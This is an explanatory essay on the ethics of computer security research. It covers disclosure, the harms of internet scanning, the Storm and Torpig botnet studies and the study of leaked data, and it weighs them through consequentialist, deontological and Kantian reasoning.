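# The ethics of computer security research: how moral philosophy judges whether a study is permissible

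## What security research does and whom it can harm

Computer security research is the study of how people can deliberately make computer systems fail, and how to prevent it. Universities, companies and government agencies employ people to do it, and hobbyists do it unpaid. Much of the work consists of attacks, such as guessing passwords, sending a program malformed messages until it crashes, or looking for errors in the mathematics behind encryption. The ethics of security research concerns which of these studies researchers may carry out, on whose machines, and what they may or must do with the results. Much of its vocabulary comes from medical ethics, but a security study can harm people who took no part in it, and criminals can use its findings in ways they cannot use most medical findings.

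### One flaw, seen from both sides

Suppose a clinic lets patients read their test results on a website. A patient logs in and opens a page whose address ends in a record number, say 4071. The patient changes the last digit and sees a stranger's blood test. The site checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the record belongs to the visitor.

That missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a system that someone could use to make it do what its owner or users do not want. A ten-line script that counts through the record numbers and saves every page is an *exploit*, a program or procedure that uses the vulnerability. An *adversary* is anyone who might run such a script in a way that harms the clinic or its patients, such as a blackmailer, a nosy employer or a foreign intelligence service. The *patch* is the change that fixes the program, here perhaps a single line that compares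 the owner of the record with the person asking for it.

People on the clinic's side have reason to look for such a flaw because patients who use the site as intended never touch the number, so even ten years of satisfied use would not reveal it. For most large systems, nobody has proved that no such flaws remain, and the evidence of safety comes mainly from failed attacks. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and authentic, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." The two AI companies added that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. That second reason assumes that somebody hostile might otherwise have found the weakness without help. USENIX, the association behind one of the field's four leading conferences, states the same assumption in its ethics guidelines for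 2026. If no adversary would ever have noticed the flaw, the research has made things worse at least until the patch arrives.

The clinic's programmers have to know which page lacks the check to write the missing line, but anyone who knows this can also write the script. The central tension of the subject is that the knowledge that lets one person repair a flaw often lets another exploit it.

Repairing a flaw sometimes takes less knowledge than attacking it. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, announced with two other government bodies that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies named no algorithm and said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Operators can fix the problem by moving to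 newer standards that rest on different mathematics, without knowing how the attack works. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will therefore keep their methods to themselves.

Even so, the two kinds of knowledge could not be fully separated. The agency also told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several encryption methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that this guidance does not describe any of those methods as broken. Yet the cryptographic programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list what the hidden discovery might be, as Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Valsorda may be wrong, but instructions precise enough for defenders to follow also give others a hint about where to look for a flaw.

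### Where the harm comes from

The clinic's patients can be harmed by how the researcher works, what the researcher publishes, or a decision to leave the matter alone.

The method can do damage before anybody has learned anything. To confirm the flaw, the researcher could open a few dozen strangers' records. Or the researcher could register two accounts and try to read one from the other, which gives the same evidence and exposes nobody. Not every study has so easy a way out. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, collect real cases:

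- Programs that scan the internet can crash devices connected to it, and they make work for network staff who take the scan for an attack.
- Researchers have put their own computers into botnets, the networks of hijacked machines that criminals run, in order to study them.
- Others have analysed password databases that thieves had stolen.
- One team sent deliberately flawed code to open-source software projects to find out whether the projects would let it in. The maintainers had not agreed to be anybody's test subjects, and the authors eventually withdrew the paper.

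Some of these methods make people lose time or money, while others cause no measurable loss. USENIX separates tangible harms, such as financial loss, from violations of rights that leave no tangible damage, such as the study of data that people want to keep private. If a researcher reads a stranger's blood test, tells nobody and forgets it, the patient is no worse off in any way the patient could notice. Ethical theories disagree about whether the patient still has a complaint.

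Publication carries different risks. If the researcher describes the clinic's flaw on a blog, an adversary can exploit it within an evening, but the clinic needs days to write, test and install a patch. The damage can also extend beyond the system studied. In *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-examine a tool that members of their own group built to test the networking software inside small devices. Adversaries could exploit the vulnerabilities it uncovered before anyone repaired them, or use the tool on products the researchers had never examined.

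Publishing a vulnerability can harm people even if nobody exploits it. *Computer Security Research, Moral Dilemmas, and Ethical Frameworks* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) describes a hypothetical wireless medical implant that extends its wearer's life by ten years on average. About 85,000 people in the United States have one. Researchers discover a vulnerability in the implant that nobody can patch because the maker has gone bankrupt, and the scenario assumes that nobody will ever exploit it. If the researchers announce it, some patients will have the device removed and lose those years, and others will keep it and live in fear. If the researchers say nothing, patients will make decisions about their own bodies without a relevant fact. Respondents to an informal poll by Kohno and colleagues disagreed about what to do. Real cases carry no guarantee against attacks, but assuming one here shows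 that disclosing a finding can itself do harm, and that there is a moral reason against withholding it even when nobody is attacked.

Keeping silent about a flaw can cause harm, even though it feels safe because it involves doing nothing. The clinic's missing check is there whether or not anybody has looked for it. In the cryptography affair, Soghoian, a critic, complains that the officials and experts who know the facts have left everyone else to work from "breadcrumbs". Soghoian expects the resulting panic to produce a rushed replacement of encryption that costs more than a planned one and knocks important systems offline. Officials have tried to calm people down. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the public need not worry about their bank accounts, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption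 threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The harm from silence still counts, even if its size is unclear.

Deciding not to study something is the hardest of these to assess. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already halted the AI companies' cryptographic research, and had proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any work that continues. Soghoian thinks a halt is unwise and will not work. If the weaknesses have always existed, stopping the search leaves the undiscovered ones to whoever keeps searching, and American laboratories are not the only ones looking. The counterargument is that a weakness nobody has found hurts nobody, and each search that stops is one fewer chance of a leak. Choosing between these arguments requires facts about who else is looking. Under the USENIX guidelines, not doing the research is sometimes the most ethical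 choice.

### Who bears it

A *stakeholder* is anyone whom a study or its publication may affect, whether or not they take part. Researchers can easily list the people close to a study, but they are more likely to forget the more distant stakeholders, who are usually more numerous.

| Where the harm arises | People close to the study | People who may never hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Participants; staff whose time or machines the test uses up; the research team, who may face legal trouble or disturbing material | People whose data sit in the files; other customers of a service that the test slows or corrupts |
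| Publication | The maker, who must repair in a hurry; the researchers, whom the maker may sue | Users of unpatched copies; users of other products with the same flaw; groups whom attackers single out, such as activists |
| Not studying or not telling | The maker, who loses the chance to repair | Everyone who goes on relying on the system, including those who would have stopped had they known |

Davis and colleagues draw a similar line between *direct* stakeholders, who are involved in the research or interact with it, and *indirect* stakeholders, who feel its consequences. These labels can mislead, because the direct group includes people whose personal data appear in a dataset. They may not know about the study, in which case they cannot refuse to be part of it.

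Cryptography research can affect people far removed from the study. Cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls and home Wi-Fi, and it helps to protect cars and a city's electrical grid (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The NSA warned, in guidance described by Matishak and Martin, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. New encryption can't protect the messages they already have, so a discovery made in 2026 may harm somebody who wrote a private letter in 2020 and can do nothing about it.

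Researchers tend to pay more attention to ethics when they can see the people a study might affect. In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, but 839 of the 1,154 did not discuss it at all. Those omissions are less worrying than they sound because most of the 839 papers offered theory, proofs, system designs or ways to detect vulnerabilities, and reported no specific vulnerability in anyone's product. But attackers can also use a method for detecting vulnerabilities, so the absence of human subjects is only weak evidence that a study can't hurt anyone.

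### Permissible, required, forbidden

An act is *forbidden* if doing it would be wrong, and *required* if not doing it would be wrong. It is *permissible* if it is not forbidden, so a permissible act may also be required. Kohno and colleagues use "morally allowed" more narrowly, for acts that are neither prescribed nor forbidden. The wider sense is more useful here because the narrower one would oddly imply that a researcher who is obliged to warn the clinic is not permitted to.

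These verdicts apply to particular acts, and a single project contains several. Testing the clinic's site with two of the researcher's own accounts looks permissible, while copying the entire patient register to make a point looks forbidden. Once the researcher knows of a flaw, warning the clinic looks required if a short email would do it. Few people think that patients have a duty to look for flaws in their clinics' websites. But one of the 24 researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed suggested that it may be unethical to refuse to do a little harm when much good would come of it. If so, some studies are duties. USENIX rightly asks authors to defend the decision to do the research separately from the decision to publish it, because a harmless study can be published recklessly, and a study that nobody should have run can reveal something that it would be wrong to hide.

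Whether a study is ethical is a separate question from whether it is legal. Changing a digit in a web address may break a computer-misuse statute in some countries even if it injures no one, while keeping quiet about a flaw that exposes thousands of patients may be legal. A lawsuit kept one paper out of the 2013 USENIX Security conference and delayed its publication until 2015, but the suit did not settle whether publishing it would have wronged anybody. The law can still supply one moral reason among several, because most people think they have some duty to obey it, and the Menlo Report, a 2012 code of research ethics for computing, includes respect for law among its principles.

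Institutional approval is separate from moral permissibility. The university board that reviewed the study of flawed code in open-source projects concluded that it was not research on human subjects, but the research community still condemned it. Conference rules also change from year to year without changing which studies are permissible. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) recommends an ethics appendix for the 2027 conference, whereas the appendix was compulsory for 2026. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of the research and of its implications.

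### Three ways of reaching a verdict

Philosophers divide moral questions into two kinds. *Normative ethics* covers which acts are right, including whether it was wrong to open the stranger's blood test. *Metaethics* covers what "right" and "wrong" mean, and whether such words describe facts or express attitudes. Nearly all disputes about security research are normative. Two reviewers can agree on what "wrong" means, or have no view on it, and still disagree about whether opening the blood test was wrong.

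They may disagree because they rely on different *ethical theories*, general accounts of what makes acts right or wrong. The security literature usually calls these "ethical frameworks". The 2025 USENIX guidelines trace weighing harms against benefits to consequentialism, and the concern for individual rights to deontology. Virtue ethics is the third main Western tradition.

*Consequentialism* is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its outcomes, or on those of the rules it follows. A consequentialist would weigh the harm the clinic study did against the harm it prevented, and compare the result with what the alternatives would have brought about.

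*Deontology* is the view that duties and rights can forbid an act even when it has the best outcome. A deontologist would ask whether the patients had a right not to have their records read. If they did, a large benefit to other patients would not by itself excuse reading them.

*Virtue ethics* starts from the character and practical judgement of the person who acts. A virtue ethicist would consider what an honest and careful person would do when they first noticed that number in the address, and whether the researcher kept clicking out of concern for the patients or for fun.

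## Judging a study by its consequences

Every consequentialist theory needs a way to rank outcomes and a rule for choosing between acts. The usual rule is to maximise, which means an act is right only if no available alternative would have a better outcome. *Utilitarianism*, the best-known version, ranks outcomes by the total well-being of everyone affected.

Utilitarians disagree about what well-being is. Some count happiness, some count whether people get what they prefer, and some use an *objective list* of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health and safety. The choice matters in security because people often prefer short passwords and put off software updates, as Kohno and colleagues note, and both habits make them less safe. It also matters for the unpatchable medical implant that nobody would ever attack. Kohno and colleagues argue that utilitarians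 of all three kinds would keep the vulnerability secret, but for preference utilitarians the argument depends on the assumption that most patients would rather not know. If most would rather know, a preference utilitarian has a strong reason to tell them.

*Act consequentialists* judge each act by its own outcome. *Rule consequentialists* ask which rules would have the best results if people generally followed them, and call an act right if it follows those rules, even when the act itself does net harm.

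Researchers have to decide before they know how a study will turn out. The standard tool is *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EV(a) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here a is an act, v₁ to vₙ are the values of its possible outcomes, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of those outcomes if the researcher does a. A consequentialist who judges acts by expected value picks the one with the highest total.

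### A scan of ten million devices

Suppose a team wants to find every device on the internet that runs a flawed version of a program, so that it can warn the owners. It sends one probe to each of 10 million devices. Each probe has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing the device that receives it, and one in a hundred crashed devices is medical. The team should expect an average of ten crashes, 0.1 of them involving medical devices.

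Suppose an ordinary crash does one unit of harm, equivalent to a lost afternoon, and a medical crash does 10,000. The expected harm is 9.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10,000, or about 1,010 units. Suppose also that 20,000 devices have the flaw, that attackers would break into 5% of them, and that the warning leads 20% of the owners to make the repair in time. That averts 200 break-ins. If each break-in would do 20 units of harm, the benefit is 4,000 units, and the scan is about 2,990 units better than doing nothing.

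All these numbers are invented, so the total matters less than how much each estimate can change before the scan does more harm than good.

| Estimate | Assumed | Verdict flips at about |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million probes | 1 | 4 |
| Share of crashed devices that are medical | 1% | 4% |
| Cost of a medical crash | 10,000 units | 40,000 units |
| Cost of an ordinary crash | 1 unit | 300 units |
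| Share of flawed devices that attackers would break into | 5% | 1.3% |
| Share of owners who repair because of the warning | 20% | 5% |

The cost of an ordinary crash hardly affects the verdict. An error of about a factor of four in any of the other estimates would reverse it, and the last estimate could easily be that far off. For *Where Are the Red Lines?*, Hantke, Roth and colleagues (2024) e-mailed 200,000 survey invitations to website operators at the sites' standard "webmaster" addresses, and 159,009 bounced. If the scanning team's warnings bounced at the same rate, they would reach about 20% of the owners. If one in five of those owners then made the repair, that would be 4% of all owners, and the scan would do more harm than good.

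Under maximising consequentialism, a scan that is better than doing nothing is still wrong if another option would be even better. If a week of laboratory tests would halve the crash rate, a team that skips them gives up about 500 units of value. If the team only wants to know how common the flaw is, it could learn nearly as much from a random sample of 100,000 devices, at a hundredth of the risk.

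The chance that at least one medical device crashes is just under 10%. If none does, the scan prevents the 200 break-ins and the only harm is a few lost afternoons. Consequentialists who judge by *actual* outcomes would call the scan right if no medical device crashes and wrong if one does, although the researchers did the same thing in both cases. Those who judge by *expected* outcomes would give the same verdict either way, and only their version can guide a team beforehand. A study that will probably go well can still fail this test. If a medical crash counted as 100,000 units of harm, the scan would still go well nine times in ten, but its expected value would be about −6,000.

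A preference utilitarian also considers what the people affected by a study want. Hantke and colleagues surveyed 119 people, nearly all of whom run websites or servers. About 58% were at least somewhat comfortable with researchers scanning their servers for vulnerabilities, and about a third were uncomfortable. When asked about a scan that accidentally crashed a server, 55% were comfortable and 38% were not. These figures probably overstate operators' acceptance of scanning, since Hantke and colleagues suspect that security-minded operators were more likely to respond.

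The survey also leaves out the operators' customers. Two thirds of the respondents were comfortable with a researcher changing a user number in a request to see whether another user's data came back, the same method that exposed the stranger's blood test at the clinic. An operator can accept the risk of a crash on the company's behalf, but the patient has more at stake than the operator when a blood test is exposed.

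### Inside two botnets

The hypothetical scan crashes devices that would otherwise have kept working. A botnet is already causing harm when the researchers begin their work, which makes that work easier to defend by its consequences.

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) studied how often spam leads to a sale. Without that number, nobody could check, for example, the claim that a single botnet, Storm, was earning millions of dollars a day from spam. Storm's "worker" machines sent the e-mails, following instructions that "proxy" machines relayed from the criminals' servers. The researchers infected eight of their own machines to turn them into proxies, then edited the instructions that passed through. The workers went on sending spam, but the links now led to harmless copies of the criminals' websites.

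Over three spam campaigns, 75,869 workers connected to the eight proxies and received orders for about 470 million e-mails. One campaign's 348 million e-mails advertised a pharmacy and led 28 people to try to buy something, about one for every 12 million e-mails. The copied shop showed them an error page at the checkout. The other two campaigns tried to trick people into installing Storm itself, but 541 machines instead ran the researchers' substitute program, which signalled that it had run and then closed.

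In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) describe taking over the whole Torpig botnet, which stole passwords and bank details. Infected machines used the date to calculate which web address to report to. The researchers reconstructed the calculation and registered some of the coming addresses before the criminals did. For ten days, until the criminals changed the program, about 182,800 infected machines sent stolen data to the researchers. They collected almost 70 gigabytes, including the contents of nearly 12 million web forms.

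The team adopted two principles: to minimise harm to victims, and to collect enough information to notify them. It therefore answered each machine with a bare acknowledgement, since a machine that got no answer would have moved on to an address the criminals owned. It could have sent a blank settings file, which might have stopped Torpig from targeting particular banks. It decided against this because the change might have had unforeseen effects on a critical computer, such as a hospital server. The researchers passed what they learned to internet providers and law enforcement, which led to the suspension of the criminals' current addresses.

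### Compared with what?

Kanich and colleagues defend their study by saying that they "strictly reduce harm". Without the researchers, the same people would have received the same spam from the same machines. The evidence for this is good, because when one of the researchers' proxies failed, its workers quickly switched to others. The researchers changed only the links, which made the spam less dangerous. If a study leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, there are no losses to weigh against the gains, and the verdict doesn't depend on guesses about how useful the results will be.

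The argument works best for the 541 machines that ran the substitute program, which would otherwise probably have been infected. The case of the 28 shoppers is less clear. If the criminals' pharmacy would have shipped what they ordered, a preference utilitarian has to count the error page as a small loss. The study also burdened people outside the botnet, as several antivirus companies spent effort making their products detect the researchers' harmless program.

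The argument is weaker for Torpig. The stolen data would otherwise have gone to criminals, so the victims were financially safer while the researchers held it. But the team could also read hundreds of private e-mails, forum posts and chats, according to Schneier on Security's *Researchers Hijack a Botnet*. Thieves looking for card numbers might never have read them. If people are harmed when strangers read their private messages, some victims may have been worse off in that respect than if the researchers had not taken over the botnet.

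A harder question is whether "what would have happened without us" is the right comparison. A maximising consequentialist compares a study with the best thing the researchers could have done instead. The substitute program could have warned people that they had nearly infected their computers, which might have protected some of them from the next trick. A warning might also have alerted the criminals and ended the study early. That would be a reason not to warn people, but it needs a separate argument from the claim that nobody is worse off.

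The comparison with what would have happened anyway also excuses too much. Suppose two thieves each copy the same clinic's patient register on the same night. Each can truthfully say that the patients would have been no better off without him, because the other thief would still have had the data. If that were a good excuse, neither thief would have done anything wrong. A consequentialist can reply that the thieves should be judged as a group, because the two thefts together made the patients worse off. But the same reply applies to researchers. If twenty teams each keep a copy of a stolen database because it is already circulating, each may add almost nothing to the risk, while together they keep the data available long after the thieves have lost interest. The baseline argument is a good defence for a team that replaces a harm with a smaller one, as Kanich and colleagues did, but a poor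 one for a team that only adds to what many others are already doing.

### Cleaning up without permission

Researchers who control a botnet can sometimes order the infected machines to remove the infection. In 2008 two researchers at the security company TippingPoint found a way to seize Kraken, a botnet of 400,000 machines, and eWeek reported an intense debate about whether to clean the machines. According to Slashdot's *Kraken Infiltration Revives "Friendly Worm" Debate*, the two suggested that they could do so by sending an update, but they did not send it.

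*A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets* (Dittrich, Leder and Werner, 2010) sets out the arguments for and against cleaning infected computers remotely, without choosing between them. The arguments for cleaning are that the harm grows the longer a machine stays infected, and that many owners don't know about the infection or can't deal with it themselves. Antivirus programs have also crashed computers, yet people still think they do more good than harm. The arguments against cleaning are that no clean-up works on every machine, that no "good worm" has ever been completely good, and that a crash could disable a system that cares for patients.

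When malware infects hospital computers, there are strong reasons both to clean up the machines and to leave them alone. Dittrich and colleagues cite reports that the Conficker worm infected critical medical equipment in American hospitals and more than 800 computers in hospitals in Sheffield.

The units from the invented scan help show what the choice depends on. Suppose a tool cleans 90% of the 182,800 Torpig machines and crashes one in a thousand, one in a hundred of the crashed machines is medical, and each infection would have done its owner only one unit of harm. Cleaning then prevents about 164,500 units of harm and causes about 18,500, nearly all of it from the roughly two medical machines expected to crash. The tool would have to crash almost one machine in a hundred before cleaning did more harm than good.

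Given these numbers, an act consequentialist would say that the researchers *must* clean the machines unless some alternative is better. On this view, it doesn't matter that they didn't cause the infections, because a harm they could have prevented counts as much as one they cause. Warning owners through their internet providers might be better, if enough owners responded.

Researchers may not know the crash rate they need for the calculation. Students and staff at the University of Bonn built a tool to disinfect computers infected with Storm and presented it in December 2008, before anyone had tested it on every version of Windows. A tool that fails on one untested version may fail on thousands of machines in the same hour, and a hospital that uses that version throughout could lose all its computers at once.

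The criminals may also retaliate. The Honeynet Project's *A new infosec era?* (2013), about a contest to seize a botnet, raises the possibility that the botnet's controllers would wipe every infected computer once they noticed. An estimate of the consequences has to include this risk, which researchers can't measure in a laboratory. So the case for cleaning infected computers is strong only when the tool has been thoroughly tested and the criminals have little chance to retaliate. The Torpig team could be sure of neither, so its caution looks right even to a consequentialist.

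### When the estimates are bad

Critics can fairly complain that nobody knows most of the probabilities in the formula. One operator told Hantke and colleagues that "you never know what kind of business workflow you're going to trigger" with a scan.

A consequentialist can reply that researchers only need to know which side of the break-even point they are on, rather than exact numbers, and that they can start small and stop if something breaks. But a small trial gives limited evidence about rare harms. If 10,000 probes cause no crash, the true rate could still plausibly be 300 crashes per million probes, and the invented scan becomes harmful at four. To be 95% confident that the rate is below four, the team would need about 750,000 probes without a crash, which is already a large scan.

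The better reply is that anyone who thinks a risk of harm matters has to estimate it, whatever moral theory they hold. Kohno and colleagues point out that if announcing a flaw would lead to more break-ins, someone who cares about rights has to consider the victims' rights too.

Bias is a more serious problem, because the researchers who make the estimates also want to do the study. They gain reputation from it, while strangers bear most of the harm. In the hypothetical scan, overstating the benefit fourfold would make a harmful study look good, and perhaps nobody outside the team would notice.

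Competition makes a harmful study more likely to go ahead, because only the most optimistic team has to judge it beneficial. Suppose five teams independently consider the same harmful study, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Consequentialists can answer that their theory defines what makes a study right but doesn't require researchers to estimate the consequences alone. If outsiders estimate them better, the theory gives researchers a reason to consult them. Hantke and colleagues propose that a trusted third party should assess large scans in advance.

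Critics object that consequentialists let small gains to many people outweigh a grave harm to a few, and better estimates wouldn't remove this objection. Kohno and colleagues imagine researchers who hold stolen data from a company that matches applicants with jobs. Many applicants have asked for every copy to be destroyed, but the data could show whether the company's AI system is biased. A utilitarian would study the data, because far more people stand to gain from a fairer system than would suffer from the study. Kohno and colleagues add that the harm from the theft has already happened. This is the baseline argument again, and it is weak here because the public copies have since been deleted, so the researchers' copy is a new risk.

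Some consequentialists give extra weight to severe harms, or to harms that fall on the worst off. In the invented scan, this could mean valuing a medical crash at 100,000 units instead of 10,000, which is enough to forbid the scan. But even with the extra weight, the scan would be permissible despite the injury to the patient if it averted enough break-ins. Many consequentialists accept this, and they have a point, because refusing to scan also has victims, though they are harder to identify.

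### Following rules instead

Rule consequentialism promises to deal with several of these troubles at once. A team that has to follow a rule has less room to talk itself into a study, and a community can learn from hundreds of studies which rules prevent harm, even if no team can predict the result of its own. Hantke and colleagues recommend practices that could serve as such rules for scans:

- Test in a laboratory first, and collect as little data as possible.
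- Check that the scanned sites stay online, and pause if one crashes.
- Scan from a fixed address, explain the study on a public page, and let operators opt out.

These rules are a small burden and would probably prevent a lot of harm, so an act consequentialist would usually follow them too. Botnets are a harder case. Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich (2011), in *Building an Active Computer Security Ethics Community*, ask whether good outcomes can justify taking remote control of other people's machines, or whether researchers should never do it. A rule consequentialist might well support a ban, because there may be several less careful teams for every one as careful as the team that studied Torpig. But a strict ban would condemn the careful team as well, and it would forbid a well-tested clean-up of a hospital network that was failing because of a worm. It is strange for a consequentialist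 to recommend following a rule when everyone can see that breaking it would do more good.

If the rule has an exception for cases where taking control would prevent more harm than it caused, it becomes act consequentialism again, and the decision returns to the people whose estimates were the problem. Exceptions work better if an outsider can check them, such as "unless the owner agrees" or "unless a court orders it".

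In practice, researchers mix the two approaches. When the Honeynet Project (2012) explained its part in taking down the Kelihos botnet, it published a draft code of conduct along with its assessment of the risks and benefits, and added that another botnet might call for a different decision. This is sensible, but if a code mainly lists what to consider, researchers must still decide how much weight to give each consideration.

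The few people who bear the harm of research benefit least from general rules. A defender of such rules can argue that everyone gains in the long run, because even if a scan crashes your server this year, other scans will protect it for the next ten. That may be true for most people with a server, but it is less true for a patient who depends on a fragile medical device, because every scan puts that patient at more risk than it puts the other people who share the benefits. The best rule for people overall may still leave the patient worse off, and a rule consequentialist would have to tell the patient to accept it.

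## Judging a study by duties and rights

A deontologist can say that the patient with the fragile device has grounds for complaint, however many other people the scans protect. On this view, people owe duties to one another individually, so researchers who break a duty to the patient wrong that patient, and benefits to others don't make up for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) counts this as an advantage of deontology over consequentialism, because it explains why certain people have standing to hold a wrongdoer to account.

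Duties of this kind limit what a person may do, even in a good cause. If breaking into one private database would stop criminals from breaking into two others, a strict deontologist would still forbid it. Critics call this a paradox, because anyone who objects to break-ins should want fewer of them. Deontologists usually answer that each person has a duty not to break in, rather than a duty to reduce the number of break-ins.

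*Negative duties* are duties to refrain from something, such as injuring people or reading their letters. *Positive duties* are duties to do something, such as helping a person in danger. Most deontologists think negative duties are stricter. They can argue that the researchers who took over the Torpig botnet were free to leave the infected computers alone, even if cleaning them would have helped more people than it harmed. The team hadn't infected the computers, but if the clean-up had crashed a hospital computer, the team would have caused that harm. But a special relationship can make a positive duty stricter. The researchers were no longer bystanders after receiving the victims' bank details for ten days, which is a good reason to think they owed the victims a warning.

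### Kant's two tests

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, stated his supreme principle of morality in several ways. Under the *universal law* formula, people may act only on a maxim (the principle behind their act) that they could want every rational person to follow. The formula works well against cheating. *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) describes how Weir and colleagues shared lists of leaked passwords only with researchers who agreed to follow accepted ethical standards. Suppose somebody agrees to this while intending to publish the lists. If everyone did the same, nobody who held a list would trust such an agreement, and the deception would no longer work. The cheat relies on other people's honesty, so he can't consistently want everyone to cheat.

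The formula is less useful for deciding whether to study stolen data at all. Few researchers could want everyone to follow the maxim "study stolen files whenever they are useful", since the files might include their own medical records, but many could accept "study stolen files if they may expose discrimination, and name nobody". Both maxims can describe the same study, so the verdict depends on how the researcher words the maxim.

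Under the *humanity* formula, people must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" is essential, because without it the formula would forbid every use of a person, and so all research on people. A survey team, for example, uses its respondents to get answers, much as a customer uses a waiter to get dinner.

To apply the formula, one must first ask whether the researchers are using anybody. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, you use a person if you intentionally do something to or with them to achieve your end, and intend their presence or participation to help. If a scan crashes a patient's device, the team has endangered the patient but hasn't used them, because the patient contributes nothing to the study. The team may still have broken the separate duty not to injure people.

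Philosophers disagree about when using someone counts as *merely* using them. The encyclopedia discusses several tests, simplified here, and each has a result that many people find hard to accept.

| Test | A use is "merely as a means" if | Awkward result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the end | The person could not adopt the user's immediate aim without giving up an aim of their own that they refuse to give up | Condemns a player who fairly beats a rival for a title both want |
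| Possible consent | The person has no chance to prevent the use by refusing | Condemns a passer-by who revives an unconscious jogger |
| Actual consent | The user does not make the use depend on the person's real agreement | Condemns someone who stands in a stranger's shadow to keep the sun out of their eyes |
| Rational consent | The person lacks good enough reasons to agree, whatever they actually say | May excuse a surgeon who kills one patient and saves five with the organs |

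All four tests normally allow research on volunteers who understand the study and are free to refuse. But passing a test doesn't make an act right. Kant thought, for example, that a person who shows contempt for somebody wrongs them, even without using them.

### The stolen job applications

Kohno and colleagues wrote three main dilemmas to set consequentialists and Kantians against each other. The second is the invented case of the stolen job applications, which utilitarians would study. A company's AI system chooses which applicants employers see. People suspect, but cannot prove, that it passes over applicants because of their race or gender, and that adversaries could manipulate it. Thieves copy all the company's data, including every application, every past match and the AI model, and post it online. A research group immediately downloads a copy. Many applicants then publicly ask for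 the data to be deleted everywhere, and all the public copies disappear. Some applicants have not told their current employers that they are looking for work, and some had answered questions about their personal weaknesses.

With the data, the researchers could find out whether the system is biased, count the people it kept from employers, and propose repairs. They would publish nothing that identified an applicant, but they would have to keep the files afterwards in case the company disputed the results. Analysts expect that in five years the company will handle a hundred times as many applicants a month. The scenario assumes that anyone who loses a place on a shortlist because of the repairs will still find a job they want. The researchers can either study the data or do nothing.

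Utilitarians who see access to suitable jobs as an objective part of well-being favour the study because future applicants far outnumber the victims. Those who count happiness or preferences must also consider that the study could upset the applicants and would go against their wishes, but they still favour it.

The Kantian verdict is to leave the data alone, and Kohno and colleagues reach it in these steps:

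1. The applicants have rights to privacy and to control over their own lives.
2. Those rights cover data that people meant to keep private, even after somebody has exposed it.
3. Even if exposure had ended the right, the applicants have explicitly asked for deletion, and the researchers would have to keep a copy.
4. Future applicants have a right to fair treatment, but violating the present applicants' privacy for their sake would treat the present applicants solely as a means.
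5. The researchers cannot escape by asking for consent, because they would have to search the stolen files to find out whom to ask.

Most of the tests in the table support step 4. The applicants want the files destroyed, so they can't share the aim of keeping them, and the researchers would go ahead despite their refusal. The result of the rational consent test is less clear, since an applicant might have good reason to accept a small loss of privacy in return for fairer hiring.

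Step 5 rules out too much. If every use of stolen contact details violates privacy, then using them to warn the victims of a theft is also wrong. But Thomas and colleagues rightly approve of Have I Been Pwned, a website that holds stolen data so that people can check whether a breach has exposed theirs. Its users want to be warned, so they can share the aim of warning them.

The rest of the argument is convincing against the study as described, but real researchers would have another option. They could delete the applications, keep the AI model, and test it on invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or gender. This might reveal the bias without using anyone's private file, provided the model's outputs did not expose what was in the files. The company could object that the model is stolen property, but that is a weaker complaint than an applicant's. The researchers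 could no longer count the people whom the system had already treated unfairly, which would be a real loss, but it would not obviously justify keeping the files.

Kohno and colleagues also assume that anyone who studies a person's data is using the person. The encyclopedia leaves open whether using someone's cells, or information such as their social media activity, counts as using the person. According to *How to Treat Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Samuel Kerstein has applied the idea to biological specimens that donors gave for one purpose and researchers used for another. A researcher who analyses what an applicant wrote about their own weaknesses makes much more use of that person's thought and effort than one who counts how often "123456" appears in a list without names makes of anyone's.

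### What researchers do with leaked data

Security researchers often study leaked passwords, partly because people may choose different passwords in an experiment than in real life. Das and colleagues used several hundred thousand leaked passwords to study how people reuse them on different sites, and worked only with scrambled e-mail addresses. Dürmuth and colleagues tested a better password-guessing program on leaked lists. Thomas and colleagues compared 28 works on data of illicit origin, including hacked forums, malware and classified documents as well as passwords. None of the studies they examined had obtained informed consent to use the data.

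Only four of the 28 works mentioned an ethics board. Two reported a board's approval and two reported an exemption. Both approvals came about because the researchers were also running surveys. Only 12 works had an ethics section, and that share is probably higher than in the field as a whole, because Thomas and colleagues chose works that discussed ethics.

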